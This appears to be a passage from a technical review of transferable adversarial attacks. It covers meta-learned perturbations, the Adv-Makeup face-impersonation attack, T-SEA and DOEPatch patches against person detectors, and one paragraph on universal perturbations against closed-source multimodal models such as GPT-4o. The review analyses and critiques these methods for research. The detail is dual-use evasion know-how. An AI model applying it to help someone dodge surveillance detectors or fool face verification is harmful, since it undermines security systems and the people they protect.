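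Targeted attacks gained far more. With input diversity, average success on five held-out models rose from 19.4% to 47.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this 28.5-point gain to the version with the blurred gradient in their introduction, but in their results that version rose only from 23.9% to 38.2%. The meta-learned runs used five inner steps and 40 rounds, which took 1,040 passes against 400 for the plain attack, and there is no targeted comparison at equal computation. Success on the surrogates also rose, from 67.4% to 95.1%. Techniques that reduce overfitting usually weaken white-box attacks somewhat, so a rise on both the surrogates and the held-out models suggests that the plain targeted attack had not finished optimising, and some of the 28.5 points may come from extra optimisation alone.

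The success rates behind the average also varied widely between target models. The targeted attack with input diversity succeeded on 62.7% of pictures against a MobileNetV2 that was a wider version of one of the surrogates, but on 3.5% against an adversarially trained Inception-v3.

Yuan and colleagues ran an ablation that is useful to anyone short of computing power. They dropped the five-model stage and updated the picture on one randomly chosen surrogate per step, which needs only 40 passes. Average success on held-out models was 79.5%, against 92.1% for the plain ensemble and 94.6% for the full method. In the full method, raising the number of models in the inner stage from three to nine almost triples the passes and adds about half a percentage point.

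### Eye shadow against face recognition

*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a patch, because its attack changes only the area around the eyes. A face-recognition model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and accepts two photographs as the same person if the cosine between their lists exceeds a threshold. Yin and colleagues optimised the weights $\theta$ of a generator, a network that paints eye shadow onto a source face, to raise the cosine with a chosen target person. The eye shadow differs from face to face, so it isn't a universal patch in this report's sense.

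In each round, two of the three surrogates are meta-train models and the third is the meta-test model. Let $T_i$ be one minus the cosine under model $i$. For each meta-train model, the method takes a trial step, $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\nabla T_i(\theta)$. It then updates the generator on both the original loss and the loss that the meta-test model gives after the trial step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{2} \nabla_\theta\big[T_i(\theta) + T_{\text{test}}(\theta'_i)\big]$$

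Additional loss terms keep the makeup looking natural. A plain ensemble needs three surrogate passes per update, while this scheme needs at least four because the meta-test model has to evaluate both trial steps. It needs more if the optimiser differentiates exactly through those steps.

Yin and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test on four face models. To isolate the contribution of meta-learning, they also trained the same generator with a plain ensemble. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 pairs of people for which the held-out model accepted the source as the target. LFW is a set of photographs from the web, and the makeup set contains high-quality portraits.

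| Held-out model | LFW, plain ensemble | LFW, with meta-learning | Makeup set, plain ensemble | Makeup set, with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 23.3 |
| IRSE50 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| FaceNet | 5.1 | 6.0 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
| MobileFace | 19.6 | 22.0 | 61.6 | 63.7 |

Meta-learning helped in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which is close to the gain Yuan and colleagues found on ordinary pictures at equal computation. Most of the method's advantage over older attacks is there without meta-learning. On the makeup set, a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method averaged 18.9%, the eye-shadow generator with a plain ensemble averaged 43.0%, and the generator with meta-learning averaged 44.8%.

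Yin and colleagues also wore the eye shadow as a temporary tattoo and tested it on two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's, where it outperformed an adversarial hat and adversarial glasses. The test didn't include a version trained without meta-learning, so it supports the makeup attack but is little evidence for the training scheme. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), a later attack, AdvEye, used the same meta-learning strategy, also to avoid overfitting to the surrogates.

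Meta-learning can also train the surrogate. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a new network so that attacks computed on it fool a set of existing source models. The training measures how well each attack transfers to the source models and adjusts the new network's weights accordingly. The attacker then needs only that one network to compute attacks, although training it takes additional computation.

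### Warm starts for new targets and fine-tuned models

A learned starting point is better suited to an attacker who needs many related perturbations. The two examples below, and a third that is claimed to transfer between architectures, all make faint changes to the whole image instead of using a patch.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attacked networks fine-tuned from the segment anything model (SAM), an open network that outlines objects in pictures. Companies fine-tune SAM on private data, such as medical scans. The attacker can read SAM's original weights but knows neither the private data nor the fine-tuned weights. Xia and colleagues expected some of SAM's weaknesses to survive fine-tuning, so they tried to capture them in one universal perturbation to use as the starting point for attacks on individual pictures.

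Xia and colleagues used Reptile to learn a starting perturbation, with two objectives as the tasks. The first is for the perturbation itself to mislead SAM's image encoder, the part that fine-tuning usually preserves, on most pictures. The second is for five further steps on any particular picture to make the perturbation much stronger. Each round adapts one copy of the perturbation to each objective, then moves the starting perturbation towards the average of the two copies. Both tasks use the same network, so the starting perturbation is not trained across different models, and its transfer depends on how closely SAM's descendants resemble SAM. Learning it takes many pictures and iterations, but is done only once, offline. The full attack also adds noise to the gradients to allow for differences between SAM and the adapted networks, so its overall success reflects both techniques.

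Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, attacked commercial models that describe pictures. Using several open image encoders as surrogates, they computed one perturbation per target image, meant to make the model describe almost any picture as if it showed the target. An attacker typically has fewer than 20 training pictures per target, so the result depends heavily on the starting perturbation. They therefore treated each target as a task and learned one starting perturbation for all targets.

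Lu and colleagues report that 50 steps from the learned start match or beat 300 steps without it. That saves 250 steps for each new target, not counting the steps needed to learn the start. If learning it took 5,000 steps, to use an invented number, the attacker would need 20 targets to make up for them. The paper's larger gains over the best universal baseline, 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, come from a method with two other new components, so they can't be attributed to the start alone. Both were also older models by 2026.

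*Meta Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) presents a single learned starting perturbation that makes networks misclassify most pictures after one further gradient step, and reports that it generalises to unseen pictures and different architectures. If the gradient for that step comes from the network under attack, the result shows fast adaptation with access to the weights, not black-box transfer.

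### The comparison that is missing

The experiments led by Metzen, Yuan and Yin each provide only part of the evidence needed to show that, with the same surrogates and total computation, a meta-learned start gives a universal patch that works better on held-out architectures than an ordinary start does. Metzen and colleagues learned starting patches, but used them to defend a single network. Yuan and colleagues compared methods on held-out networks at equal computation, but did not learn a starting point or make a patch. Yin and colleagues trained a localised attack with a proper control, but they learned a generator rather than a starting patch, and the two versions they compared used different numbers of passes.

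Such a test would have to count the passes used to learn the starting patch. With three surrogates and five inner steps, one Reptile round takes 15 passes, while one step of a loss ensemble takes three. The schedule that Huang and colleagues used for one detector, extended to three, allows 231,000 passes. That is enough for 77,000 ensemble steps from an ordinary start. If half the passes go to learning a start, the attacker gets 7,700 Reptile rounds and 38,500 ensemble steps. For a single patch, the learned start has to make up for the 38,500 missing steps. If the same start is used for 50 patches with different targets, learning it takes only 2,310 passes per patch.

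*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition* reports that how well a patch transfers is sensitive to its initialisation, so one random start is a poor control for a learned one. A fair test would run several random starts and report the spread. It should also include the method from Metzen and colleagues' own attacks, which is to paste in many photographs, run them forward through the model and start from the one with the highest loss. Choosing a start this way needs no inner loop or backward passes, and it might capture much of the benefit of a learned start. Until someone runs this comparison on held-out detectors or classifiers, the best available guess at what meta-learning adds to transfer is the gain of about 2 points from holding back a surrogate, which comes from attacks of a different kind.

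## One detector made to act as many, 2022

Each detector an attacker adds to an ensemble increases the computation needed to train a patch. Huang and colleagues instead trained their patch against a single detector, making small random changes to the pictures, the detector and the patch at every step. They called the method T-SEA, for Transfer-based Self-Ensemble Attack, because random variants of one detector take the place of several detectors. Their patch transferred far better than the earlier patches they compared it with, but much of the improvement came from two changes to the training settings that were unrelated to ensembles.

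### A detector as part of the data

Huang and colleagues described network training as a search for a function $f$ with $f(x) = y$, where $y$ is the correct label for the picture $x$. They described patch training as a search for a patch $\tau$ that makes the result wrong, $h_\tau(f, x) \neq y$, where the function $h_\tau$ represents the patch's effect and takes both a detector and a picture as inputs. Since the detector is part of the data, an attacker can train on altered copies of it as well as on altered pictures. An attacker can also restrict the patch during training to limit overfitting, as engineers do with a network.

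In full, the learning-theory bound behind this analogy says that, with probability at least $1-\sigma$,

$$R_D \le \hat R_S + \sqrt{\frac{\log c + \log (1/\sigma)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat R_S$ is the average loss on the $N$ training samples, $R_D$ is the expected loss on new samples from the same distribution, and $c$ is the measure of complexity. A low training loss guarantees a low loss on new samples only if the square root is small.

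For a patch, $\log c$ is large. T-SEA's patch is 300 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 270,000 numbers. If each number can take 256 values and $c$ is the number of possible patches, $\log c$ is about 1.5 million. With the 614 INRIA training pictures and one detector, the bound's square-root term is about 49. The loss is an average confidence between 0 and 1, so a bound this large doesn't constrain it. Reducing the square-root term to 0.1 would take about 150 million samples. Subtler measures of complexity would give smaller numbers, but Huang and colleagues did not calculate one.

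A tighter bound would still not cover unseen architectures. With one surrogate, all 614 samples contain the same detector, so the guarantee covers only new pictures shown to that detector, which is the white-box case. Randomly varying the detector extends the guarantee to other random variants of it. Faster R-CNN isn't a random variant of YOLOv2, so the bound does not cover it.

Later theory addresses part of this problem. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treated the surrogates as draws from a distribution of classifiers and defined the transferability error of an attack on one picture as

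$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

where $L_P$ is the expected loss over the whole distribution of classifiers, $z$ is the attacked picture and $z^*$ is the best attack possible within the same limit on pixel changes. They proved that this error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and the average loss on the surrogates. They also derived a bound that doesn't require the surrogates to be independent, a more realistic setting for networks trained on the same data. In their analysis of simple networks, the complexity term shrinks with the square root of the number of surrogates, so an attacker with one surrogate gets no reduction. The result still covers only targets from the same distribution as the surrogates.

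*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, whose first author, Huanran Chen, also worked on T-SEA, points out that attackers usually have too few surrogates for such bounds to guarantee much. It adds that variants of one model tend to be less effective surrogates than separately trained models. The case for T-SEA therefore depends on its experiments.

### Altered pictures, a shaken detector and a patch with holes

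T-SEA first alters the training picture. It may flip the picture left to right, crop and resize it, rotate it slightly or shift its colours a little. Huang and colleagues kept the changes mild because they wanted pictures that could occur naturally. The detector then finds the people in the altered picture, and the method pastes in the patch afterwards. The augmentation therefore varies the people and backgrounds around the patch but doesn't change the patch's own pixels. In the input diversity method of Xie and colleagues, by contrast, the picture was resized with the attack already in it.

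To vary the detector, Huang and colleagues used ShakeDrop, a technique that other researchers had developed for training networks. Many networks consist largely of residual blocks, which add the output of a few layers, $F(z_l)$, to the input of those layers, $z_l$. ShakeDrop multiplies the added part by a random number:

$$z_L = z_l + (\beta + \alpha - \beta\alpha)\, F(z_l)$$

The variable $\beta$ is 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 2. When $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 1 and the block works normally. When $\beta = 0$, the multiplier is $\alpha$. For example, if a block has an input of 2.0 and its layers add 0.5, the normal output is 2.5. With $\beta = 0$, the output is 2.1 if $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2.9 if $\alpha = 1.8$. The multiplier averages 1, so the variants vary around the original network.

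The backward computation uses a similar formula with a new random variable $\gamma$, which has the same distribution as $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial z_l} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial z_L}\left(1 + (\gamma + \alpha - \gamma\alpha)\frac{\partial F}{\partial z_l}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the loss. Because $\gamma$ can differ from $\beta$, the gradient may come from a slightly different variant than the one that processed the picture. The optimiser therefore cannot rely on the exact strength of any one block. A patch that still works should depend less on the surrogate's particular weights, though every variant keeps the surrogate's layout of layers and candidate boxes.

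The formula requires residual blocks, which the standard YOLOv2 network does not have. Huang and colleagues got their best transfer with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, but their paper does not explain how they applied ShakeDrop to it.

The third device is cutout. With probability 0.9, T-SEA fills a square around a random point in the patch with plain grey. The square's sides are 0.4 times as long as the patch's, so it covers at most 16% of the patch, and about 13% on average because it often extends past the edge. This trains the patch to work without any one region, much as dropout, which randomly switches off units, trains a network to work without any one unit.

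Cutout is easier to understand as another kind of augmentation, which trains the patch in many damaged versions. Huang and colleagues described it as a way to reduce the patch's complexity, the $c$ in the bound, but $c$ does not formally change, because the finished patch has no hole and the optimiser can still reach every possible patch.

### The learning rate and the size of the patch

Before adding these devices, Huang and colleagues changed two settings of AdvPatch and called the result the enhanced baseline. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, they describe the changes as slight adjustments.

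The first concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the pixels. AdvPatch lowers it when the loss stops falling. Huang and colleagues noticed that the loss sometimes levelled off temporarily, at a flat spot with lower values beyond it. AdvPatch then cut the learning rate sharply, and the patch never got much further. Their replacement multiplies the rate by a decay factor $\mu$ only if

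$$\ell_t - \ell_{t-1} < \varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}}{\ell_t} < \varepsilon_2$$

where $\ell_t$ is the mean loss in round $t$ and both thresholds are 0.0001. As printed, the rule also lowers the rate whenever the loss falls, because the difference is then negative. They probably meant the size of the change. If so, a loss of 0.2 must change by less than 0.00002 between rounds before the rate falls, which would happen only when training has almost stopped.

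The second change was to shrink the patch during training. Huang and colleagues reduced its length from 0.20 to 0.15 of the length of the person's box, which cuts its area by 44%. They argued that a patch trained at a small size has to rely on large, simple patterns, which survive shrinking better than fine detail. A caption in the paper states the opposite, that a large training size lowers the test score faster, but the caption is probably wrong because the text and the listed settings agree with each other. In testing, the patches covered the same area whatever their training size.

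Two other papers make it plausible that such settings matter a lot. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), patches trained over different ranges of sizes were tested over the full range, and their success depended heavily on size. This is a reason to choose the training size carefully, but it does not show that smaller is better. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022), a patch 80 pixels square had still not removed every detection after 15,000 rounds at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02, while one trained at a rate of 0.5 did so within 5,000 rounds. That experiment did not measure transfer, but it shows that a poor learning rate can easily make a patch look weaker than it is.

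There may be a third difference. AdvPatch's published loss uses the highest objectness score in the picture, while the enhanced baseline's algorithm averages the detector's confidences. Huang and colleagues don't list this among their changes, and the average may just be over the pictures in a batch.

### Eight surrogates

Huang and colleagues trained a patch on each of eight detectors in turn and tested it on the other seven. The table gives mAP on the INRIA test images, and a lower score means a stronger patch.

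| Surrogate | White-box, AdvPatch | White-box, T-SEA | Held-out average, AdvPatch | Held-out average, T-SEA | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 1.73 | 36.46 | 9.16 | 27.30 |
| YOLOv3 | 13.89 | 5.76 | 57.19 | 40.28 | 16.91 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 1.39 | 0.51 | 61.83 | 47.93 | 13.90 |
| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 4.22 | 36.17 | 14.18 | 21.99 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 14.50 | 4.11 | 55.90 | 42.35 | 13.55 |
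| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 1.37 | 48.25 | 19.59 | 28.66 |
| Faster R-CNN | 8.62 | 3.08 | 26.75 | 10.91 | 15.84 |
| SSD | 15.10 | 5.13 | 51.61 | 19.29 | 32.32 |

T-SEA outperformed plain AdvPatch on every surrogate and on every held-out average, by about 21 points on average. The choice of surrogate matters at least as much. T-SEA's held-out averages range from 9.16 with YOLOv2 to 47.93 with YOLOv3-tiny, a spread of almost 39 points. Plain AdvPatch trained on YOLOv2, YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN transfers better than T-SEA trained on YOLOv3.

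Each average leaves out a different detector, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but this explains little of the difference. On the six detectors included in both averages, T-SEA averages 9.95 with YOLOv2 as the surrogate and 41.83 with YOLOv3.

The white-box score does not help an attacker choose a surrogate, since YOLOv3-tiny has the lowest white-box score in the table and the worst transfer. A patch trained on a detector is also not always the best one against it. The YOLOv2 patch left YOLOv3 with a score of 4.48, while the patch trained on YOLOv3 left it with 5.76. Wu and colleagues had also found that their YOLOv2 patch beat the Faster R-CNN patches on Faster R-CNN. YOLOv2 seems to be an unusually good surrogate for this older group of detectors, though neither group of researchers explains why. Patches trained on the two tiny models transfer worst, so an attacker who picks a small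 detector to save computation may lose more transfer than T-SEA can recover.

### How much the self-ensemble adds

For YOLOv2, Huang and colleagues also published results for the enhanced baseline alone, so the effect of the two changed settings can be separated from that of the three randomized techniques. The grey column shows the results for the control patch.

| Detector | Grey | AdvPatch | Enhanced baseline | T-SEA |
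|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 67.75 | 5.66 | 3.61 | 1.73 |
| YOLOv3 | 76.22 | 40.26 | 15.32 | 4.48 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 80.69 | 18.07 | 5.50 | 2.41 |
| YOLOv4 | 75.22 | 48.49 | 18.58 | 5.68 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 76.89 | 24.44 | 13.39 | 7.75 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.86 | 43.38 | 9.77 | 6.91 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.75 | 39.27 | 29.73 | 16.38 |
| SSD | 72.05 | 41.28 | 23.82 | 20.55 |
| Held-out average | 74.95 | 36.46 | 16.59 | 9.16 |

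T-SEA's score is 27.30 points lower than AdvPatch's. The new schedule and patch size account for 19.87 of those points, or 73%, and the three devices for the other 7.43. Most of the gain in points therefore comes from better tuning of an existing method. The devices compare somewhat better in proportional terms, since points get harder to gain as the score nears zero. The new settings cut the score by 54%, and the devices cut what was left by 45%.

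The settings contributed more than the devices on six of the seven held-out detectors. The exception was Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage design in the group, where the settings contributed 9.54 points and the devices 13.35. Random variation may therefore help most against a target built differently from the surrogate. But this is weak evidence from one detector, and SSD, which also differs from the YOLO family, gained only 3.27 points from the devices.

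Better optimisation improved AdvPatch's white-box score by only 2 points but its held-out average by almost 20. A patch can thus seem fully trained on its surrogate while still transferring poorly. By contrast, Xie and colleagues had found that for faint perturbations made for one picture, more steps on one network reduced transfer. Patches probably overfit less because they are trained on hundreds of pictures. Retuning AdvPatch achieves most of T-SEA's gain, so testing a new transfer method against AdvPatch with its original settings is likely to exaggerate the new method's benefit.

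Huang and colleagues' table also includes the cloak patch of Wu and colleagues, with a held-out average of 59.42, and a patch designed to look like a natural object, with 61.45. Both are much weaker than AdvPatch and only about 15 points below grey. Wu and colleagues reported strong transfer for their patches under their own test conditions, so this ranking may partly reflect how Huang and colleagues sized the patches.

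### The ablation on YOLOv5

To measure each device separately, Huang and colleagues added them one at a time with YOLOv5 as the surrogate.

| Method | White-box | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced baseline, as labelled | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| + image augmentation | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| + ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| + cutout | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

Augmentation made the usual trade-off, weakening the attack on the surrogate and strengthening it on other detectors. The other two techniques strengthened the attack on both, and cutout halved the white-box score. The 288 pictures in the white-box test were not used in training, so a technique that stops the patch from overfitting the training pictures can help on the surrogate too.

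The first row of this ablation is almost certainly mislabelled in the November 2022 preprint. Its two figures are identical to AdvPatch's YOLOv5 figures in the main comparison. The enhanced baseline more than halved AdvPatch's held-out average on YOLOv2, so it is unlikely to have matched AdvPatch to two decimal places on YOLOv5.

If the row really shows AdvPatch, and Huang and colleagues added each device to plain AdvPatch, then the devices gained 5.83, 8.85 and 15.71 points individually. These gains add up to 30.39 points, slightly more than the 28.66 that the complete method gained. The complete method also includes the new schedule and patch size, which would then have added nothing beyond the devices, although they produced most of the gain on YOLOv2. The gains from the different parts would have to overlap a great deal for this to happen.

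The other possibility is that they added the devices to the enhanced baseline and printed the wrong figures for it. If the baseline changes had helped by the same proportion as on YOLOv2, the correct starting figure would be about 22. Each device alone would then have made transfer worse, and all three together would have gained only about 2 points.

The ablation therefore cannot establish how much each technique contributes. If all three rows had the same starting point, it does support ranking cutout first, ShakeDrop second and augmentation third. It also supports combining them, since all three together did far better than any one alone.

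Another experiment on YOLOv5 varied the rule that turns gradients into pixel changes. The rules included Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which are common optimisers for training networks. They also included three methods from research on attacks: the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum iterative method (MIM).

| Update rule | Held-out average, AdvPatch | Held-out average, T-SEA |
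|---|---|---|
| Adam | 48.25 | 19.59 |
| SGD | 55.97 | 15.85 |
| MIM | 33.51 | 15.43 |
| BIM | 32.93 | 19.15 |
| PGD | 38.70 | 18.06 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that T-SEA works with any of these update rules, which the table supports. Replacing Adam with BIM improved AdvPatch's transfer by 15 points, about as much as cutout appears to add. T-SEA's scores differ by at most about 4 points, so the choice of rule matters much less once the other techniques are in place.

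### Other pictures and other laboratories

All the patches above were trained and tested on INRIA pictures. Huang and colleagues also tested the YOLOv5-trained patches on 1,684 COCO pictures of people and 559 pictures of people from security cameras (CCTV).

| Test pictures | AdvPatch, white-box | AdvPatch, held-out | T-SEA, white-box | T-SEA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 13.39 | 48.25 | 1.37 | 19.59 |
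| COCO | 45.83 | 52.54 | 37.28 | 38.87 |
| CCTV | 38.07 | 34.08 | 38.71 | 19.91 |

T-SEA kept an advantage of about 14 points against held-out detectors on both new datasets, but it didn't solve the problem of transfer to new pictures. On COCO, the surrogate's own score rose from 1.37 to 37.28, so changing the dataset weakened this patch twice as much as changing the detector did. Mild flips, crops and colour shifts of 614 pedestrian pictures evidently do not match the variety of COCO.

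On the CCTV pictures, T-SEA was no better than AdvPatch against the surrogate it was trained on, and it worked much better against held-out detectors than against that surrogate. Without a control patch for these pictures, it is hard to tell whether the patch transferred unusually well or the held-out detectors were bad at detecting any covered person. Huang and colleagues also displayed the patch on a tablet computer, and neither YOLOv5 nor SSD then detected the person, but this was one demonstration and not a measurement.

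Later papers that used T-SEA for comparison found it weaker than first reported. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* gives T-SEA a score of 1.73 on YOLOv2, the same as the original figure, so YOLOv2 was probably the surrogate. On the five held-out detectors that both papers report, T-SEA averages 16.3 in the later paper, against 7.2 in Huang and colleagues' table. The original enhanced baseline averages 15.8 on the same five, so the three devices seem to add nothing in this comparison. T-SEA scored 12.35 on YOLOv8 and 11.89 on YOLOv9, both newer detectors, which suggests that its transfer extends to later members of the YOLO family.

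Cao and colleagues also ran T-SEA with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. In one of their INRIA tests, it lowered mAP to 31.61, while the highest of the eight scores that Huang and colleagues report for that surrogate is 26.46. The usual attack success rate in that test was 53.42%, and a stricter version, which does not count people whom the detector still partly marks, was 24.51%. Both papers that retested T-SEA used it as a rival to their own methods, and differences in patch size or ground truth could explain much of the gap. Still, the original scores near 10 look more like a best case than a typical result.

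### Cost, and detectors built on transformers

On the same schedule, T-SEA needs no more surrogate passes than AdvPatch, up to about 77,000. It draws only one random variant per step, whereas Lin and colleagues' darkened copies took five passes. Flipping a picture or greying part of a patch takes almost no time, and ShakeDrop only multiplies some numbers inside a pass the attack already runs.

Each step also needs a forward run on the unpatched pictures to locate the people. With fixed training pictures, an attacker could do this once per picture and store the boxes. Augmentation changes the pictures every time, so the attacker must find the boxes again, which adds up to 77,000 forward runs without a backward computation.

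Huang and colleagues did not train a patch against an ordinary ensemble of several detectors with the same schedule and patch size. Their results therefore support T-SEA as the best of the single-detector methods they tried, but do not show that one varied detector can replace three real ones. The schedule alone improved AdvPatch so much that it would probably improve an ensemble too.

Image augmentation and cutout work with any detector, but the paper states that ShakeDrop cannot be applied directly to detectors built on transformers. It doesn't explain what prevents this, and it leaves a replacement to future work. Transformer layers also add a branch's output to its input, so the same formula could be written for them. An experiment would have to show whether the resulting variants still detect people well enough to be useful surrogates.

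Two studies have tested how well attacks computed on transformers transfer to other models, though neither trained a universal patch. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) computed attacks on transformer classifiers and tested them on DETR, a detector that uses a transformer. It reports clear improvements over attacks without its method. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) attacked DETR models directly, and the attacks transferred well to other versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. This second result suggests that random variants of a DETR model, which would all share its architecture, might improve transfer within the DETR family but do little against convolutional detectors.

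## Better ways to combine surrogates, from 2023

T-SEA suits an attacker who has one detector, but an attacker with several has to combine them. Averaging their losses tends to produce a patch that works mainly on one of the detectors. The patch attacks DOEPatch (2023) and AdvAD (2026) adjust the weight of each surrogate's loss during training. The Common Weakness Attack (2023) weights the surrogates equally and changes how the patch is updated at each step.

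### More weight for the detector that still works

Min-max weighting is a few years older than DOEPatch. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a test on four classifiers of handwritten digits, using faint changes to single pictures. With equal weights, the attack fooled all four on 48.17% of pictures, because it did well on two and much worse on the other two. With min-max weights, it fooled all four on 90.16%. The attack was trained on all four classifiers, so this is evidence of better balance between known models, not of transfer to unseen ones.

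Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, applied the idea to object detectors. They printed a pattern on a T-shirt after training it with a model of how cloth wrinkles when a person moves. Against YOLOv2, their shirt had a physical success rate of 57%, compared with 18% for AdvPatch printed on a shirt. They expected transfer to drop sharply in front of a camera, so to fool Faster R-CNN as well, they trained on both detectors together. Their objective was

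$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w_i-\frac{1}{N}\Big)^2 + \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $\phi_i$ is its average loss on detector $i$, and $g$ is a penalty on rough patterns. The weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The inner maximisation picks the weights that are worst for the attack, so it favours the detector with the highest loss. The middle term is a regulariser that keeps the weights closer to equal, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. With $\gamma = 0$, the detector with the highest loss gets all the weight. As $\gamma$ grows very large, the weights approach equality and the method approaches a loss ensemble.

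For a fixed pattern, the best weights have an exact solution, which *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) gives in a general form. With two detectors it reduces to

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\phi_1-\phi_2}{2\gamma}$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit. Suppose the losses are 0.2 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 2$, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives −1.5 for the first detector, so the weights are 0 and 1. Two detectors share the weight only while the gap between their losses is smaller than $\gamma$.

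### DOEPatch

Tan and colleagues used the same objective in DOEPatch with $\gamma = 0.1$, which is close to training on the worst case alone. At each step they updated the patch with the weights fixed, then fixed the patch and moved the weights a little towards the detector with the higher loss, rather than solving for the weights exactly. If the losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.6, the first detector's weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.34, 0.20, 0.07 and then 0 in four updates. In real training, the second detector's loss falls once the patch starts to fool it, and the weights can swing back. They warn that large swings can stop the training from settling, and that very small ones can leave the loss stuck.

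Adjusting the weights takes little compute because it needs each detector's loss but no gradient through the detector. The number of surrogate passes is therefore the same as for a loss ensemble. Recomputing the losses after each patch update adds at most one forward pass per surrogate.

DOEPatch also uses a detection loss that lowers the "person" confidence of every candidate box scoring above 0.4, whereas AdvPatch's loss lowers only the highest score. Tan and colleagues trained patches with this loss on single detectors too, so we can see how much the ensemble adds. The table gives AP for people on the INRIA test pictures, scored against the dataset's labels. A dagger marks a surrogate. The two versions of Faster R-CNN use VGG16 and ResNet-50 as their feature extractors.

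| Patch trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | YOLOv4 | Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.68 | 87.00 | 91.04 | 94.60 | 90.53 |
| Random noise (control) | 76.85 | 85.95 | 87.32 | 91.67 | 83.37 |
| YOLOv2 (AdvPatch) | 12.59† | 70.08 | 65.23 | 65.46 | 74.17 |
| YOLOv2 | 15.02† | 59.73 | 61.06 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv3 | 65.99 | 32.89† | 85.70 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
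| Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 75.56 | 80.28 | 50.97† | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 + YOLOv3 | 13.19† | 29.20† | 60.91 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 + Faster R-CNN (VGG16) | 59.64 | 45.09† | 47.10† | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| All three | 27.90† | 45.35† | 46.23† | 70.85 | 74.95 |

Tan and colleagues' patch trained on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 lowers AP on the held-out YOLOv4 by 50.55 points, against 29.14 for AdvPatch. Their patch trained on YOLOv2 alone lowers it by 45.11 points, so the new loss and other training changes account for about 16 of the 21 extra points, and the second detector for about 5. On the held-out Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, the two-detector patch lowers AP by only 18.55 points, and random noise lowers it by 7.16.

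Adding Faster R-CNN to the surrogates made the patch weaker on most of the other detectors. On YOLOv3, the patch trained on YOLOv3 alone lowered AP by 54.11 points, and the patch trained on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN lowered it by 41.91. The patch trained on two YOLO models and Faster R-CNN was 27 points weaker on the held-out YOLOv4 than the patch trained on the two YOLO models alone. It was also 3 points weaker on the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN, although one of its surrogates had the same two-stage design.

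The ensemble of YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN is better evidence for combining detectors. On all three of its held-out detectors, it beats the better of the two patches trained on YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN alone by 5 to 11 points. But on YOLOv4 it is 25 points weaker than the patch trained on YOLOv2 alone. YOLOv2 was also the best surrogate in Wu and colleagues' experiments and in T-SEA, and no combination here makes up for leaving it out.

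Tan and colleagues also compared min-max weighting with fixed weights. When the surrogates were YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, min-max weighting beat a plain average by 2.4 and 7.1 points on the surrogates and by 1.5 points on the held-out Faster R-CNN. It helped much more when the surrogates were YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. With equal weights, the patch lowered Faster R-CNN's AP to 50.29 but left YOLOv3 at 82.66, barely below its score with random noise. With weights of 0.05 and 0.95, YOLOv3 fell to 40.25 but Faster R-CNN stayed at 76.45. Three settings in between were no better at fooling both. Min-max weighting lowered the two surrogates to 45.09 and 47.10. It also lowered the held-out YOLOv2 to 59.64, compared with 69.88 to 78.41 for the five fixed settings.

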